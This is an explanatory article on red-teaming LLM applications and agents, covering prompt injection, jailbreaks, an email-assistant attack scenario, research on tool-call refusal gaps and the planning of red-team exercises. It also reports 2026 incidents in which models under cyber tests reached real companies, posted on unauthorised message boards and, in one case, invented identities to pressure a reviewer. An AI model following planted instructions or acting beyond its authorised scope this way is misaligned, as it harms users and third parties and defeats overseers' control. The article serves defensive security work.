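# Red Teaming of LLM Applications and Agents

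## What is an LLM agent, and what is red teaming?

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it with the owner's permission. The attackers, called the red team, act as a plausible adversary would and report the weaknesses they find so that the defenders can fix them. The method began in the military and spread to computer security. In the last few years, artificial intelligence developers have also applied it to products built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

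A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. An application adds instructions, data sources, filters and an interface. An agent is an application in which the model also chooses actions and carries them out through tools over several steps, such as searching a mailbox, running code or paying an invoice. The harness is the software that connects the model to those tools. It builds the model's input, runs the actions the model requests and enforces permissions, which define what the agent may do and when it must ask a person first.

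### From war games to chatbots

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the US military was formally using "red team" by the 1960s for groups that modelled Soviet behaviour, while a blue team stood for the United States. The aim was to find flaws in one's own plans. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares red teamers to the Devil's Advocate, the church official who argued against candidates for sainthood.

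Majumdar and colleagues date red teaming's move into computing to the 1980s, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, began using independent evaluators to probe classified systems. In the 1990s, specialists hired to do similar work were often called "tiger teams". *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a set of briefing slides from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes an exercise held from 9 to 13 June 1997 as the first large-scale test of the US response to an attack on its information infrastructure, and lists significant vulnerabilities in military information systems. An NSA red team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces. The National Security Archive, a nongovernmental group that published documents on the exercise, says it led directly to what became US Cyber Command. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, red teaming spread through US government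 agencies, and red teams increasingly tested buildings and staff as well as networks.

The US government's computer security definition of a *red team*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reproduces in its glossary, reflects this history. It describes a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" that aims to improve security by demonstrating what successful attacks can do and what works for the defenders. In penetration testing, a related practice, experts look for vulnerabilities in a particular computer system, whereas a red team starts from an adversary and asks what that adversary would go after.

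*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was an early proposal to bring red-team exercises to AI. It named two suitable areas: cyberattack and defence with AI, and adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs that make a model fail. AI red teaming drew wide public attention in August 2023, when the White House co-hosted a contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference, and thousands of attendees signed up to test eight LLMs. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the challenges mostly involved getting a model to misbehave, for example by confidently stating a wrong answer to a maths problem or revealing a fake credit card number. The US government also included red-team safety tests in an order on AI, which has since been rescinded.

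### Why people argue about the term

CSET doubted that the DEF CON contest was really red teaming. In computer security, red teamers break into something or simulate the damage of a real attack, whereas prompting a chatbot until it produces hate speech is closer to stress testing. Using the term mainly for this kind of prompting also favours safety, which concerns harm from misuse or malfunction, over security, which concerns defending a system against hostile people who might steal the model or the data it can reach. CSET also worried that if a rule requires "red teaming" and nobody has defined it, a company can comply by doing almost anything.

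Majumdar and colleagues object for a different reason. They see the original practice of red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that started before anyone had built anything and could conclude that a project did not need AI. Attacking a finished model leaves out most of that. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) is closer to CSET's position and treats AI red teaming as a specialised branch of computer-security red teaming. Security teams would contribute mature tools and habits, AI teams would contribute their knowledge of how models fail, and both would test the parts of a system that contain no AI. These critics disagree about the origins of AI red teaming, but they agree that too much testing stops at the model.

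Red teaming has no agreed definition. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* calls the meaning "fuzzy" and notes that writers have not even agreed on whether to hyphenate the term. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* is more useful because it proposes questions for any exercise to answer. These include what is being tested, what the threat model is (who the attacker is, what they can see and change, and what they want), which vulnerability the team is looking for, and what counts as success. Without those answers, readers learn very little from being told that a company red-teamed its product.

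CSET's doubt about prompting is partly justified for a chatbot, where a successful prompt produces only bad text. In an agent, the same sort of text can lead to a sent email or a deleted file, which makes prompting much closer to hacking. The reason is how the harness assembles the model's input.

### One stream of text

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a model's input as a single continuous stream of tokens, the numbered fragments into which software cuts text. The stream contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, the earlier conversation, any web page or email that a tool has fetched, and the model's own reasoning. A person using an email assistant sees a separate chat box, message list and perhaps settings page, but the model doesn't receive this layout.

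Labels divide the model's input into roles. A system label marks the standing instructions, a user label marks what the person typed, and a tool label marks material from outside. System instructions outrank the user's messages, and the model should use the content of a tool result without obeying any instructions in it. Developers train the model to follow this ranking, but no separate mechanism inside the model enforces it.

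NIST (2025) says the lack of separate channels for data and instructions underlies many security vulnerabilities in LLM applications, and likens the problem to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous. He points out that programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the user's text to the database in a form that the database will never treat as a command. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and has no equivalent way to separate data from instructions. He expects that developers may never eliminate prompt injection and will have to limit the damage instead.

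Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, which role the model was assigning to a piece of text. When text imitated the style of a trusted role, the model assigned it that role even if the text was labeled differently. The degree of this confusion, measured before the model produced any tokens, predicted whether an attack would succeed.

This affects how to interpret a passed test. A model might resist a command hidden in a web page because it has identified the page as outside content, in which case the wording of the command hardly matters. Or the command might resemble attacks in the model's training data, in which case a new wording may succeed. Ye and colleagues believe that current defences rely mostly on this resemblance. They point to models that score almost perfectly on standard tests but fail close to 100 per cent of the time against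 human red teamers and adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises in response to the defence.

### One agent turn

A turn runs from the user's message to the agent's reply, and the agent can do a lot in between. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the sequence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using an example in which the user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

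1. The harness assembles the prompt. Besides the request, it includes the standing instructions, a list of available tools with a description of each, an account of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask the user, and details such as the current folder.
2. Software converts the prompt into tokens, and the model generates new tokens in response. These form either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call.
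3. Here the model requests a tool call. The request is a short structured record: the name of a tool (the shell, which runs commands on the computer), the arguments (a command that prints the README file) and an identifier. At this point nothing has happened on the user's machine.
4. The harness reads the record, runs the command and appends both the request and the resulting output to the prompt.
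5. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model writes a message for the user and requests no further tool call.

The model therefore never touches a file or a mailbox itself. It writes a request, and the harness turns the request into an action. This makes the harness a natural place to refuse a request, though how much it can restrict varies. Codex, for example, has a sandbox that limits which files and networks a command can reach, but it covers only the built-in shell tool. Tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits. Many of these tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for linking agents to tools and data.

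Two features of the loop help an attacker. First, each new prompt contains the entire previous one, so a hostile sentence in the second tool result is still in the input at the twentieth step unless the harness has condensed the conversation. Second, the final message is only part of what the agent produces. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it changes on the machine, while its closing message may be a single line reporting that the work is done.

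### Who attacks whom

Three attacks exploit the shared stream, and people often confuse their names. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes an input to get the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as giving dangerous advice.

Direct prompt injection also comes from the user, but it targets the application. For example, a user of a customer-service assistant might add text meant to override the designer's instructions, perhaps to extract those confidential instructions or to misuse the assistant's tools. According to NIST's *prompt injection* entry, the weakness is that the application joins untrusted input to a prompt that a more trusted party wrote.

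In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that the agent will later read, and may never open the application. David C describes a recruiter who uses an LLM to score CVs, and a candidate who hides an instruction in a CV for the system to approve it. NIST stresses that the user, who is the attacker in the other two cases, is often the victim here. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, because it uses the user's authority to follow a stranger's instructions.

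The line between jailbreaking and prompt injection is disputed. Simon Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about LLM security, complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. He also objected that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning misclassified jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. The 2025 edition groups jailbreaks and direct prompt injection under "direct prompting attack", and some inputs fit both descriptions. Red teams use the distinction to decide which attacker to imitate. A tester looking for jailbreaks plays a malicious user, while one looking for indirect injections plays an outsider who can do little more than send the user an email.

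### The email assistant

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which reports a public red-teaming competition, includes a test scenario that illustrates the indirect attack. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The assistant's mail tool returns the contents of the inbox, which include a notice about an important deadline and what looks like a marketing email. An attacker wrote the marketing email and hid an instruction in it to mark the deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary.

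If the attack works, the model requests a tool call that marks the notice as read, the harness carries it out, and the model then summarizes the remaining mail. The user later misses the deadline. The agent's actions are all ordinary for an email assistant. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions close to the agent's real task, so a rule that blocks strange or unrelated requests would probably let this one through.

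The user sees the request and a summary that looks fine. Most agents also log their tool calls, and the log would show the notice being marked as read, but these logs are long and few people could check them all. The unread flag might have caught the user's eye in the inbox, but marking the notice as read removed it.

The agent sees its standing instructions, the user's request and every email that the tool returned. The deadline notice and the marketing email are both labeled as tool output. That label should warn the model against following the attacker's instruction, but it also applies to the deadline notice, which the user most needs to hear about. The label also does not show that the marketing email is fake.

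In the test, the attacker controls only part of one email. Before writing the injection, participants could read the conversation up to that point. They knew the exact tool call they were trying to cause and could see which tools the agent had already used, though not the tools' full definitions. A real sender would rarely know this much and would first have to find out, for example, how the mail system identifies the deadline notice. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. Their test does not cover an attacker who watches how the agent responds and follows up with a second email.

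## How does testing an application differ from testing a model?

A tester with access only to the language model could not have found the fault in the email assistant, because the model alone has no inbox, no marketing email from a stranger and no way to mark a deadline notice as read. A tester who imitated all of these would be testing a small application rather than the model alone.

In a typical model test, someone sends prompts to the base model, without any product's instructions, tools, data or filters, and reads the answers. In an application test, the red team attacks the assembled product. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call the first concern "upstream" and the second "downstream". They point out that safety engineers traditionally work downstream, for example by assessing a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, whereas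 researchers on advanced AI usually study a model without any one use in mind.

| | Model test | Application test |
|---|---|---|
| Thing tested | The base model | The model plus its harness, tools, data, filters and permissions |
| Attacker's position | A user typing prompts | A malicious user, or an outsider who can only plant content |
| Channels of attack | The prompt | The prompt, emails, web pages, files, tool descriptions and ordinary software flaws |
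| What counts as failure | A harmful answer | A harmful answer or a harmful action |
| What the tester must simulate | Little beyond a conversation | A user, realistic data, working tools and the product's defences |
| Who can repair the fault | The model's developer | Often the application's developer or a tool's supplier |

An application can take a harmful action without producing any harmful text. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 participants attacked a simulated email assistant. At three of the four levels, the goal was to make the assistant send a one-word confirmation to a particular address. The text of that email was harmless, but the organisers counted sending it as a failure because the user had not asked for it.

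Google made a similar distinction in its rewards for AI bug reports, which depend on what an attack makes the application do, not on how the attacker manipulated the model. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, jailbreaks and prompt injections are out of scope as content problems. But OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door among the qualifying bugs.

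Application tests take more work to build than model tests. For the email contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues needed a database of invented emails, software to pick the ones relevant to a request, a simulated user, a tool for sending mail and several defences. To succeed, an attacker's email had to reach the model, escape detection and cause a tool call with the right arguments. About 29,000 distinct submissions triggered the tool, but only about 3,000 of those also got past the defences. Someone scoring the model alone would have counted all 29,000. The simulation was still much simpler than a real office, because the user at each level always made the same request.

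The two kinds of test also lead to different fixes. A company that builds an email assistant on another firm's model usually can't retrain the model, but it can remove one of the assistant's permissions or add a confirmation step. EU law also sets separate duties for model providers and system providers.

### Safe models in unsafe products, and the reverse

Even if the email assistant's model refuses every harmful question in a standard test, it may still comply with the attacker in the deadline scenario. The attacker asks it to mark a message as read, which is a routine action, so training the model to refuse dangerous requests is unlikely to prevent the attack.

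Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that a model often lacks the context it would need to recognise harm. A phishing email, for example, may look like any other message about a deadline. The malicious part is the linked page or the attachment, which the model writing the email never sees, so the only sure way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with misuse by the user and think their argument applies less strongly to prompt injection. That seems right for the email assistant, because its model sees the hostile instruction and might recognise that it came from a stranger.

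Openly harmful requests cause trouble too, because a model can refuse in words and still act. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six leading models tools from six regulated fields, including finance and law, and tried to get them to misuse those tools. Every model sometimes requested a forbidden tool call and then refused in its final message. There were 219 such cases even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised. The cases vary in seriousness, and they include models fetching a sensitive record and then declining to reveal it. Fetching a record may do little damage if nobody sees it, but a refusal that follows a sent email comes too late to stop it.

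The same experiment shows how a product can be safer than its model. In some runs, software outside the model blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' results. Cartagena and Teixeira detected no clear change in how often the models tried forbidden calls. But under a neutral system prompt, the rate at which a forbidden call ended with personal data in the answer fell for all six models, by 6 to 31 percentage points. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified a jailbreak in its reasoning but still requested four sets of production credentials, reasoning that the access controls would decide whether to allow it. The controls blocked the request.

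Suppose the email assistant used a weaker model that obeys any instruction it reads, but the harness let it only read messages and show the user a summary, so it could not send, delete or mark anything. A hostile email could still make it leave the deadline notice out of the summary. That might be bad enough, but the notice would stay unread in the inbox, and the attacker could not use the assistant to send mail to the user's colleagues. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, likewise note that an email agent's permissions limit what a hijacker can do. They hijacked all 63 real email applications they tested, and 22 vendors acknowledged the risk, so it seems unwise to rely on the model to resist.

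### Which model-level findings carry over?

A model's refusal rate when tested alone is a poor guide to its refusal rate inside an application. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first alone and then inside five scientific agents. When an automated attacker reworded each request in light of the model's replies, it succeeded on 2 per cent of requests against GPT-5.5 alone and on 38 to 60 per cent against the agents. Even without rewording, GPT-5.2 complied with 2 per cent of the requests on its own and 72 per cent in one of the agents.

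Other combinations were no worse than the bare model, and one agent cut the adaptive attacker's success against GPT-5.2 by 20 points. Lee and colleagues do not yet know which parts of a harness cause these changes. The cause could be the instructions, the tools, the repeated calls to the model or some mixture, so nobody can predict a new agent's effect without testing that agent.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, found a similar gap in five open models. They wrote matched versions of each request, with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10 and 52 per cent led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. The tool versions also named particular tools, so the wording may account for some of the gap. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. It suggests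 that models with tools refuse less often partly because the original request becomes less prominent as tool results pile up. Repeating the request and image just before the final answer restored some of the refusals.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found much smaller average effects. It scored 60,112 answers from six models, tested alone and in three kinds of harness. Two of the harnesses changed average safety scores by less than two points, and the third lowered them by 7.3. The third harness split each question into pieces for separate model calls and often dropped the multiple-choice options, so the models were partly answering a different question. The tests measured bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal, all of which can be judged from an answer alone. They did not measure whether a model would take a forbidden action. The averages also combine large shifts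 in opposite directions. On the flattery test, the third harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Attack prompts that succeed against a model work only some of the time against an agent built on it. In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) took 15 prompts that had broken an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, and inserted them at 29 points in a sales-analysis agent that used the model. On average, the prompts worked 57 per cent of the time as user messages and 40 per cent of the time in tool results. The team also developed new attacks inside the agent, which achieved some harmful goals that their attacks on the model alone had not. They call these weaknesses "agentic-only", which may be too strong, because they chose goals that had failed in one earlier run and gave the attacks on the agent five rounds of revision, compared with four for the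 model alone. Some of the difference could therefore be luck or extra effort.

The choice of model still matters a great deal inside a harness. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) compared two models in the same coding harness. Both completed 97.2 per cent of ordinary tasks, but their attack success rates differed by 39.3 percentage points. In *ClawSafety* (2026), attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 40.0 per cent of the time in one harness and 48.6 per cent in another, while attacks on the next safest model succeeded 55.0 per cent of the time. Training a model to refuse in text can also make its actions safer. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a small pilot in which such training reduced the rate of harmful tool calls by 20 to 62 percentage points in three models, though in a fourth it reduced harmless calls as well as harmful ones.

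A product team can therefore use model tests to shortlist models and learn which weaknesses to look for, but it should not expect the product to fail at the same rate as the model.

### Microsoft's hundred products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on the work of Microsoft's AI Red Team, which has carried out 80 operations since 2021, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. Only 24 per cent of the products were models. The rest were applications and features (45 per cent), plugins (16 per cent) and copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants (15 per cent).

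The team describes each weakness by naming the system, the actor, the method, the underlying flaw and the impact. In its worked example, which is close to the email assistant, a scammer sends an email with a hidden instruction to someone whose copilot summarises mail, and the copilot shows them a malicious link. The flaw is that the model has difficulty separating instructions from data. The impact depends on where the link leads, so a tester cannot work it out from the model's answer.

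Bullwinkel and colleagues offer eight lessons, four of which apply directly to whole systems. One is to start with what the system can do and where people will use it, because the same model poses very different risks when it helps with creative writing than when it summarises patient records.

Attackers don't need to compute gradients, which are calculations from a model's internals that show how to change an input to get a desired output. Gradient-based attacks usually require full access to the model, which outsiders rarely have. Attackers can often do enough damage with simple prompts and weaknesses elsewhere in the product.

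The team also distinguishes red teaming from benchmarking, which scores a model on a fixed set of questions. New products create harms that nobody has written questions for yet. In one operation, the testers connected a model to speech software to see whether it could run a scam by voice. The risk came from combining the two, and written questions would probably have missed it.

The remaining system-level lesson is that language models amplify existing security risks and add new ones. In a video-processing application, the team found an outdated software component that could have let an attacker reach internal resources. Prompting the base model would not have revealed the flaw, and fixing it did not involve the model. The other four lessons concern automation, human judgement, the difficulty of measuring some harms, and the never-ending work of securing a system.

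This is a company's account of its own work, consisting of lessons and case studies rather than failure rates. It shows that serious faults occur outside the model, but not how common they are compared with faults inside it.

### The complaint that red teaming is too narrow

Majumdar and colleagues propose "micro-level" red teaming for the model and "macro-level" red teaming for the whole life of the system, which they divide into inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, a red team for the email assistant might ask whether a summarising tool needs permission to change messages. During maintenance, it would check whether anyone would notice the assistant's behaviour drifting. At retirement, it would ask what happens to the stored mail.

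Majumdar and colleagues argue that some faults appear only when components interact, so testing each part separately will miss them. For example, an email filter may work and a model may usually ignore strange instructions, but the harness may add a label to messages that pass the filter, which makes them look more trustworthy to the model. They say testers should reassess the system's risks when they find a weakness in the model, and use what they know about how people use the system to guide the model tests. They also recommend shared channels for reporting flaws, since one model's weakness may affect many companies.

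They admit that their plan would require making organisational changes and developing tools to trace faults across components. They also accept that computer-security methods may not transfer well to systems that behave differently from one run to the next.

The experiments with scientific agents and tool calls support Majumdar and colleagues' complaint about testing only the model. There is much less evidence for their wider programme. They argue for it from history and systems theory, and do not report a trial in which red teaming at inception or retirement prevented harm. Their definition of red teaming is also so broad that it could worsen the vagueness that worried CSET, because a firm that held a planning workshop and one that attacked a working agent could both claim to have done red teaming.

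### The case for testing the model

*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful.

One reason to test the model is that thousands of products may use it. If its developer finds and fixes a weakness before release, all of those products benefit, including those from small firms with no red team. Testing each product separately would uncover the same weakness repeatedly, and most of the testers could not retrain the model to fix it. Someone who downloads an open model can also run it without a product's filters. That leaves only the safeguards in the model itself, and further training can weaken even these.

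Dangerous capabilities provide another reason. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) based on the model's lack of dangerous capabilities. If skilled testers cannot get meaningful help with a cyberattack from a model, its developer has a reason to think that products built on it will not provide that help either. If they can, the developer has to test how well the safeguards hold against determined attackers.

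Narayanan and Kapoor would agree with some of this. They exempt a few kinds of content from their argument, such as child sexual abuse material, because it is harmful however it is used. They also want red teams to give early warning of what attackers could achieve with the best models. This tests capability, though they expect most of the resulting defences to be outside the model.

However, developers build harnesses to make models more capable, so testing a model without good tools may understate what it can do. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 50 difficult science questions, and it answered 62 per cent correctly on its own and 70 per cent in one of the agents. The difference is only four questions and could be chance. Still, anyone who argues that a model is safe because it can't do something should test it with the best tools an attacker could plausibly supply.

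Lee and colleagues also recommend testing the bare model alongside the agent, so that a tester can tell whether a weakness comes from the model or the harness. For the email assistant, the tester could give the model the same messages and see whether it follows the stranger's instruction. If the model ignores the instruction but the assistant follows it, the assistant's developer should look for the cause in the harness. If both follow it, the model's developer needs to know as well, because other products built on that model may have the same weakness.

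## How is a red-team exercise on an agent planned and run?

Suppose a company wants to give the email assistant to its staff and asks a red team to attack it first. The assistant can search a mailbox, read messages, mark them as read and send replies. The company wrote the harness, rents the model from a developer and uses another firm's mail service. The stages of this invented exercise follow published guidance, chiefly the *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security.

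### Authorisation and scope

The team first needs written permission from everyone whose systems it will attack. The company can authorise attacks on its own harness, but not on the mail service, which belongs to someone else. The company's contract with the model's developer may also restrict hostile prompts.

The company and the team then agree on what to test. OWASP recommends giving priority to applications that handle sensitive data or trigger business actions, so an email assistant ranks well above a program that sorts text into categories. The scope should list the systems and types of test to include and exclude. For the email assistant, the team may send hostile emails to test accounts, but it may not write to real employees or try to overload the mail service.

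A useful aim for the exercise is to find out whether an outsider who can only send emails can make the assistant send, change or hide something against the user's wishes. This is more useful than aiming only to "check that the assistant is secure", because the team would never know when it had finished checking.

This stage produces a signed authorisation and rules of engagement. OWASP's suggested rules cover approved tools, data handling, communication, escalation and emergencies. For an agent that can send email, the rules should also name someone who can stop the test at any hour.

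### An inventory of tools, data and credentials

Next, the team lists everything the assistant can reach. For each tool, it records what the tool does, whose account it uses and whether the harness requires the user's approval before running it. The team also checks what each credential permits, because an access token issued for reading mail may allow sending or deleting it too. In that case, only the harness prevents the assistant from doing more than its designers intended.

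OWASP's guide describes attacks on Microsoft Copilot, shown at the Black Hat security conference in 2024, that exposed sensitive data mostly by exploiting loose search permissions rather than weaknesses in the model. A tester who had listed what the search tool could reach might have found this problem before writing any hostile prompts.

The result is an inventory and a diagram of how data moves through the system, with a mark wherever untrusted material enters. For the email assistant, the most important entry point is the inbox, since anyone who knows the address can send text to it.

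### The threat model

The team can now decide which attackers to imitate. The main one is a stranger who wants the user to miss a deadline. The stranger can email the user but cannot see the mailbox, the assistant's instructions or its replies. The team might also imitate a dishonest employee who uses the assistant directly, or a supplier who tampers with one of the assistant's tools.

Testers may be given more information than the attacker they imitate would have. OWASP points out that "black-box" testing, in which testers see only what an outsider would, does not suit every application. Access to the tool list and logs can save the team days of guessing, but the team must then report which attacks depended on that access, since an outsider might not be able to repeat them.

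This stage produces a written threat model and a list of test cases. Each case names an attacker, a way in, a target action and the evidence that would count as success. Several public frameworks help teams avoid forgetting something:

- MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with case studies. MITRE, a US nonprofit, modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. It helps a team describe what an attacker would do, and gives different teams a shared vocabulary.
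- The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) released in December 2025 with input from more than 100 contributors, is a list of priorities. It includes agent hijacking, tool misuse and privilege abuse, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *OWASP Releases First Top 10 List Targeting Security Risks* (2025). A team can use it to check its test cases for gaps.
- The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) is about the testing itself. The alliance, a nonprofit that promotes secure computing, wrote it for testers and developers of agents. *Cloud Security Alliance (CSA)*, an online summary, lists twelve categories of threat and four phases: preparation, execution, analysis and reporting.
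- OWASP's 2025 guide covers generative AI in general. It divides testing by layer: the model, the safeguards around it, the wider system, and the assistant in use by people and other agents.

The similarity between the task lists in the OWASP and Cloud Security Alliance guides is weak evidence that either list is complete, because the guides are not independent. OWASP's guide credits its twelve agent-testing tasks, which range from control hijacking to untraceable actions, to a draft called "Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide". OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* describes the alliance's guide as a joint project.

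The frameworks differ on what counts as a failure. Suppose the assistant leaves the deadline notice out of its summary when nobody has attacked it. ATLAS is of little use here because there is no attacker. OWASP's guide would include the error, since it covers misleading output and treats the model itself as a possible adversary. The agentic Top 10 also covers more than outside attackers. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) lists cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads to others, among the ten.

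OWASP's publications also differ on how much ordinary security testing belongs in the exercise. Its web page *AI Red Teaming* contrasts AI red teamers, who craft prompts and hostile documents, with conventional ones, who scan networks. The 2025 guide also covers servers, software suppliers and access controls. This broader approach makes more sense for an agent, given that Microsoft's red team found a serious flaw in an outdated video component.

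Some of the guide's other advice suits few product teams. For example, it recommends finding out how many layers the model has, which a company that rents a model usually cannot learn and does not need to know. OWASP describes the guide as a primer and has since published a more practical manual. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, describes eight phases, including one that tests whether an attack can outlast a single session by corrupting the agent's memory.

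Teams can combine frameworks. Cyber Security News reports that OWASP's 2026 list of risks for LLM applications links each risk to ATLAS and the agentic Top 10. For the email assistant, the team could take attack techniques from ATLAS, check them against the agentic Top 10 and follow either guide's procedure.

### The test environment

The team then builds a copy of the assistant that can't reach anyone outside the exercise. The copy has the same model, harness, filters and permissions as the real product, but its mailboxes belong to invented people and its credentials work only in the test. When the copy sends an email, a test server stores the message without delivering it.

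The mailboxes need enough ordinary mail to make the task realistic. OWASP warns against using real people's data without consent and anonymisation, so the team writes its own newsletters, invoices and deadline notices. It also saves a copy of the starting state and restores every mailbox after each attempt, so that a hostile email from one attempt doesn't affect the next.

Containment matters because the team is trying to make the assistant misbehave. If an attack succeeds in a live mailbox, a real colleague may receive a fraudulent message or a real document may leave the company. This stage should produce the test environment, a list of the ways it differs from the real product, and a record of the checks that nothing can get out of it.

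### When tests reached real systems

Between July and September 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI models had reached real systems or people during cybersecurity tests. These were mostly capability tests rather than red teaming of products. To measure how well a model could attack a simulated network, testers told it to attack one, often with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The incidents show how test environments fail, but they provide little evidence of how easily a stranger could hijack an email assistant.

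OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes internal tests in July in which the company's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

In tests at Irregular, a security firm that evaluates models for AI developers, models were supposed to have no internet access, but someone had left a connection open, so they didn't need to break out. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs, in six of which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in total. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had exploited a real website during an Irregular test.

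Google confirmed in September that Gemini had accessed three real companies' systems during a test in May, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google said the model stopped once it determined the companies were real, and that no damage resulted. Geller (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, links the case to the same faults in the test environment that affected OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The phrase "broke out of sandbox" in Geller's headline is misleading, since Irregular attributed the access to an internet connection left open by mistake.

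The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the code's reviewer. The reviewer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

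#### Isolation

Before the exercise starts, someone should try to break out of the test environment. Anthropic and Irregular both believed their environment was offline, and Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. The check should include any internal service the test machines share with the rest of the company, because OpenAI's models reached the internet through shared infrastructure.

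An invented name in a scenario can lead an agent to attack a real system. One of Irregular's fictional companies had the same name as a real internet domain, and models attacked that domain. The email team should use only addresses that it controls or that internet standards reserve for testing.

#### Scope

Anthropic incorrectly told Claude that it had no internet access, and the instructions did not limit where it could look. Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the incidents. One older model continued after recognising that a target was real, whereas a newer one stopped. With so few cases, this difference may not reflect a general improvement.

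According to OpenAI, UK AISI's instructions identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain what the agents could do on the internet. *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a dispute over how to interpret these instructions. Some critics said evaluators should expect a model to hack real systems if doing so might help it complete a hacking task. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, thought the agents had clearly exceeded their assignment.

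UK AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid manipulating people, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. It also cannot be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real. It now advises evaluators not to rely on a model to stay within its limits. A team should still write down the scope for both the people and the model, but it has to enforce that scope through the network.

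#### Stopping

UK AISI ended the runs within about an hour of its first alert, but the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring. UK AISI is now adding monitors that watch each test as it runs and can block actions outside the test's scope.

OpenAI's case also shows why a team needs a rule for when to restart testing. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages and using the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed after some repairs. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days. If the email assistant does something unexpected, the team should not resume testing until someone has explained the behaviour and told everyone responsible for the test.

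Agents also need a way to give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. Some of UK AISI's agents wrongly believed that their task had no permitted solution. This applies most directly when a red team uses an agent as the attacker. That agent should have a time limit and permission to report failure.

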